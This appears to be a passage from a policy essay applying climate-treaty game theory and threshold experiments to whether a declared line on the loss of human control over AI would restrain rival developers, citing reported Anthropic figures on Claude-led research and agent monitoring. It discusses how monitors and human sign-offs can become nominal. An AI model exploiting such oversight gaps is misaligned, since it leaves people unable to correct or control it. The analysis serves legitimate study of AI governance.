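How likely this is is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while AI still needs people to work alongside it, wages and taxes keep much of their importance. The comparison with oil states also has a well-known exception in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while.

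The difficulty with a danger line is that nobody knows where the point of no return would be. Kulveit and colleagues list its location among the questions researchers still have to answer. Climate economists have studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

### When the threshold does the enforcing

A country that cuts emissions to slow gradual warming pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, so it has an incentive to let others make the cuts. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asked whether that incentive would remain if crossing a known threshold would cause a catastrophe.

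He starts from an experiment by Milinski and co-authors. Six players each received €40 and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each time. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything.

If nobody pays, each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, for an expected €4. If everyone pays €2 a round, the fund reaches exactly its €120 target and each player keeps €20. A player who expects the other five to pay should therefore pay too, because otherwise the fund would miss its target and his expected payoff would be far below €20. But a player who expects the others to pay nothing should also pay nothing. The players need to coordinate on paying, and once they have, nobody gains by paying less.

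Only half of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett thinks this was mainly because the players could not talk to one another, and that a treaty would solve the problem, since "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". If one country refused to join, the other five would pay €84 between them instead of €100, and the holdout would have to pay the missing €36 or risk losing everything. Either way it would end up with about €4 instead of €20, so it would have no reason to stay out.

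This works only if the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the cost of avoiding it and the parties know where the threshold is. If they don't know, one more tonne of emissions only slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, rather than crossing a known threshold. The emitter keeps the whole gain from that tonne but shares the added risk with everyone, so it again has an incentive to emit too much. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do doesn't create this incentive, because the parties still know exactly where they have to stop.

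### What players did with their pledges

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups still cooperated to avoid a loss when they did not know how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's chips fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Students first announced a non-binding pledge, then contributed in private. Ten groups played each version of the game, and the threshold averaged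 150 chips in every version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None for certain; one group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

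Cooperation fails somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, and the theory predicts the threshold at 15.8 chips, where a player's gain from keeping an expensive chip equals her expected loss. If the group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe, a player who keeps one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up her €0.05 return, so she gains €0.95. With a range of 10 chips, her missing chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so she contributes. With a range of 20, it adds only a 5% chance, an expected loss of €0.75, so she keeps the chip.

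The players did not become less honest as the range of possible thresholds widened. They were students from the same university, and they kept their word only when that served their interests, which is close to the pattern Downs and his co-authors described in treaties. Barrett and Dannenberg mention an estimate that the polar ice sheets "tipped" in the past between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. If the real threshold is that uncertain, fear of crossing it may do little to hold countries back.

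Students playing once for a few euros are poor substitutes for governments or AI companies, which deal with one another for years and can retaliate. The experiments may also make cooperation look easier than it is. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier studies told players the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds for a real threshold. It also describes research on shared resources in which people who were less sure how much was available tended to overestimate the amount and take too much. Developers unsure of the point beyond which human control can't be recovered might likewise assume it is far away.

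Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when they face only gradual damage. By that evidence, talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably helped, though perhaps not enough.

Knowing the threshold much more precisely could also help. In an experiment described in Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, a warning partway through narrowed the possible threshold to between $84 and $156 for some groups and between $108 and $132 for others. Only the narrower warning made a significant difference, and the researchers estimate that people need to know the threshold to within about 10%. Climate science cannot yet provide that precision. Hurlstone, White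 and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, see the Paris Agreement's two temperature limits as a sign of deep uncertainty about where the danger begins.

### Grading each other's pledges

The Paris Agreement relies on governments reviewing one another's pledges, and AI companies now promise a similar review by outside evaluators. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review makes people contribute more.

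They put 195 students into groups of five. Each student had five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones, at the same prices as before, plus €19 they could not contribute. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer the catastrophe, which cost each member €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group gave all 100. Each student would take home €24 if the group gave everything and €14.50 if it gave nothing. But any single student did better by keeping their own chips, whatever the others did.

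Each group chose a target, its members announced pledges, and then they contributed in two rounds. In some groups, members also graded one another on the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is a fail. They graded after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end.

Grading raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. Grades at the end had the largest effect, with groups contributing 19% more than those without grades. That lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, which would be a worthwhile reduction if real, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. In every version, average contributions fell short of pledges, and pledges fell short of targets.

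The grades were sensible. Students who could see only pledges gave better marks for bigger ones. Once they could see contributions, they graded those instead, and at the end they marked down people who had promised a lot. But a bad mark carried no penalty, and students could ignore it.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation in their experiment, although they think it can act as a safeguard. Outside evaluators at AI companies could still be useful, because an agreement that does have penalties needs someone to find violations.

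### Five rivals and a line nobody can see

An invented example shows how the threshold argument would apply to AI. Five rival developers can each take one more step towards handing decisions over to AI systems. A developer gains 5 by taking the step, but if any developer crosses the danger line, each of the five loses 100.

If everyone knows that the next step crosses the line, a developer that takes it while the others hold back gains 5 and loses 100. That leaves it 95 worse off, so it will hold back without any law or fine. But it needs some assurance that its rivals will hold back too, because if one of them crosses anyway, it loses the 100 regardless and is better off crossing as well to gain the 5.

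Now suppose the line is equally likely to lie at any of the next 50 steps. Taking one step has a 2% chance of crossing it, which gives the developer an expected loss of 2. Since the developer gains 5 from the step, it goes ahead, and so do the other four. Together they run a 10% chance of crossing. Each then has an expected loss of 10 against a gain of 5, so all five would have been better off holding back.

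Whether developers hold back depends on the width of the range in which the line could lie, as it did in the laboratory. A developer that considers only its own losses will hold back if the line lies somewhere within the next 20 steps or fewer. For the five developers together, holding back is worthwhile if the range extends up to 100 steps. When the range is between 20 and 100 steps wide, all five want everyone to stop, but none has a reason of its own to do so.

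If the developers would notice crossing the line, they learn something from each safe step. After 30 safe steps, only 20 possible positions for the line remain, the expected harm of a further step equals its expected benefit, and they might stop. By then they would have run a 60% chance of crossing. But the erosion of human control may produce no visible event. If the developers wouldn't notice the crossing, they would learn nothing from 30 seemingly safe steps. Each new step would still have a 2% chance of being the one that does the damage and would still look worth taking, so they would take all 50.

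Declaring a line at the present position doesn't change these numbers. If all five promise to stop, a developer that breaks the promise is still 3 better off. A penalty of more than 3 would deter it, and a charge of 8 would make it pay for the risk it imposes on the other four. The EU's emissions permits work roughly this way, by putting a price on each tonne.

The example assumes a cliff, a single step at which each developer loses 100. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe many small losses that reinforce one another and only later become irreversible. If the damage is spread evenly over all the steps, even a developer with perfect knowledge would not benefit from restraint, because each step would bring it a small loss and a larger gain. A declared line on loss of human control would therefore probably bind developers only if crossing it carried a penalty, or if they cared about more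 than their own losses.

### Racing at a known risk

Rival developers may neglect safety even when they know exactly how dangerous that is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

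How much a team minds losing is its "enmity", e. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If n teams race without knowing anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
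|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. More surprisingly, so does public information about each team's skill. The leading team then drops its precautions just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, and if the two are well matched, that can mean dropping nearly all its precautions.

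This complicates the case for having developers publish how advanced their AI systems are so that the public can see a line approaching, because rivals can read the same figures. But Armstrong and colleagues' model concerns information about skill. Information about precautions could have the opposite effect, since a company might slow down if it could check that its rivals had done so. Armstrong and colleagues don't model an agreement to slow down, though they mention agreements as a way out of the race.

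The model leaves out a good deal. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that precautions don't always slow developers down, because they need some safety just to make a system that works, and suggests adding a government regulator to the model. The model also has one winner and one moment of disaster, which suits the danger of a single runaway system better than a slow loss of control across many companies and offices. Still, it shows that agreeing on where the danger lies would not be enough if companies mainly fear coming second.

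### Finding something to count

Kyoto's limits were meaningful because everyone counted tonnes of emissions in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the erosion of human control. Economic measures include AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. In culture, researchers could track how much widely read or watched material people still create. In politics, they could measure the complexity of new laws, since citizens can't easily challenge a law they can't understand. Some of these measures would be hard to define, and none specifies a level at which developers should stop.

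Anthropic has published one indicator of this kind. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

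The index covers one company's research, not courts, ministries or the wider economy. It is still relevant to human control, because people who no longer understand how their company builds its models will find it hard to correct the models. The index also suggests that a line might leave little time to act. Two readings can't establish a trend, but if the share rose by another 25 points in six months, it would pass half in early 2027.

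Anthropic compiled the figure from its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A company could lower such a share by breaking projects into smaller tasks or by giving a person a token part in each. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI carries its own risk. These weaknesses may be tolerable in a voluntary report, but they would matter much more if a high reading obliged the company to stop.

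The word "supervises" can also describe very different levels of attention. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. People cannot read everything 30,000 agents do, so this may be a reasonable way to use their time. But the number of decisions a person examines might be a better measure of human control than the share of work that AI leads.

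Other figures from Anthropic give different impressions of how much AI has sped up its work. Its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), which adds that the real productivity gain is unclear. Yet in August Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

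These figures can all be correct. If writing code takes up half of a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. A company in a hurry would therefore gain the most speed by removing the human reviewers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode control in this way.

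Whether a developer had crossed the line could depend on the choice of indicator. A limit of twice the old output would already have stopped Anthropic if it applied to code, but not if it applied to research speed, which is much harder to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to the kind of survey the company used. A line drawn at full automation might also come too late, because METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

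### Reasons to think a line would bind

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, whereas nearly two hundred states negotiate on climate. Members of a small group can more easily reach an agreement and monitor one another, and in the race model, fewer teams usually mean less risk.

But having few developers doesn't remove the temptation. In the five-rival example, a developer's expected loss from a step is 2 whether it has four rivals or forty. The decisions also involve many more people than the developers. The companies supply the AI, but control passes to it when millions of employers, officials and ordinary users rely on it. A line for developers could limit what those people can buy in future, but not how much they delegate to the systems they already have. Rivals that agree with each other to hold back may also face the kind of antitrust claims that American states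 made against the banks.

A declared line could also give everyone the same place to stop. A company might be willing to stop if its rivals did, but not know where they would stop. In Barrett's game, the players had two stable outcomes, and a treaty helped them settle on the better one. Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators within days, so one company's public commitment can evidently prompt another company to make the same one.

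But a declared line helps developers coordinate only if they want to. The laboratory groups with a wide range of possible thresholds also proposed targets and announced pledges, and most of their members then gave less than they had promised. Companies are most likely to converge on a line that requires little sacrifice, as many of the Paris pledges do.

The best argument for declaring a line is probably that legislatures can write it into law and judges can treat it as evidence of what a company knew to be dangerous. The Dutch judges in Urgenda used governments' own statements in this way. They also rejected the defence that one country's share of the harm was too small to matter. A developer accused of contributing to a slow loss of control would have an obvious defence of the same kind.

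But those judges had an accepted figure to work from. The order against Shell failed because there was no such figure, and none exists for human control either. A court could more easily enforce a specific duty, such as having a named person approve each major training run, than a general duty to keep people in charge. Courts would still act slowly. The Dutch courts took about six years to decide Urgenda, while the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

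### Reasons to doubt it

Whoever goes past a limit keeps the gains from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will work to get around it, and that limits on AI's influence will mostly serve as stopgaps. For example, a hospital that saves money by letting AI decide whom to treat first has a reason to call the AI's decisions "recommendations" and have a doctor click to approve them.

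A price can change that calculation. Power companies in Europe also gained by burning coal, and they burned less when permits and taxes made it expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But it is harder to decide what to tax in AI than in carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas an AI system that schedules deliveries and one that drafts legislation may earn the same revenue but affect human control very differently.

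Rival states are harder to bind than rival companies in one country. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have lost the most influence. Anthropic made a similar point about companies in June 2026, according to The Next Web, saying that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. It supports a joint pause instead, which would have to be verifiable across countries. President Trump has called fears about AI's risks "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

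One answer is that Washington and Beijing could both have a selfish reason to stop, because no government wants to lose control of its own country. This is Barrett's argument again, and it requires both governments to expect the same loss, which they may not. A ruler might welcome AI officials who never refuse an order or build a following of their own, because they seem to increase his control, even if citizens feel they are losing theirs. He might notice only later that he depends on them.

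Outside pressure might hold developers to a common line even if shared fear doesn't. Barrett and Dannenberg say that countries facing an uncertain threshold need deliberate ways to enforce an agreement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. A large market could similarly be closed to AI products from developers that ignored the line. That would have less effect on a state that mainly wants AI for its own army and police.

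If the measurement were disputed, any developer could deny having crossed the line. A simpler rule would help, because an inspector can more easily check whether a person approved a training run than whether AI "led" a quarter of the research. But a developer could also more easily follow the simpler rule without keeping people in control. A manager who approves a thousand decisions an hour has hardly any control, even though the records show that a person approved every one. Inspectors could test for this, for example by inserting bad proposals and counting how many the manager rejects, but they would need the kind of access that companies have so far been reluctant to give in full.

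Finally, whoever declares a line can usually move it. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause when no model had yet triggered it, and Germany abolished its yearly emissions limits for each sector after transport repeatedly exceeded its limit. A line on human control would be especially easy to move, because a developer could argue at each step that people were still in charge, and might be right about any single step.

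Putting the line in a statute would make it slower to change, and giving the decision to an outside body would take it away from the company that wants to continue. The line should still be changeable, because the first version would be largely a guess and might prove too strict or too lax. A more modest rule would allow changes but require whoever makes them to keep publishing results against the old line, as UNEP did when it replaced its 1.5°C scenario. This would not stop a determined developer, but it would make it harder to hide how far the line had moved.
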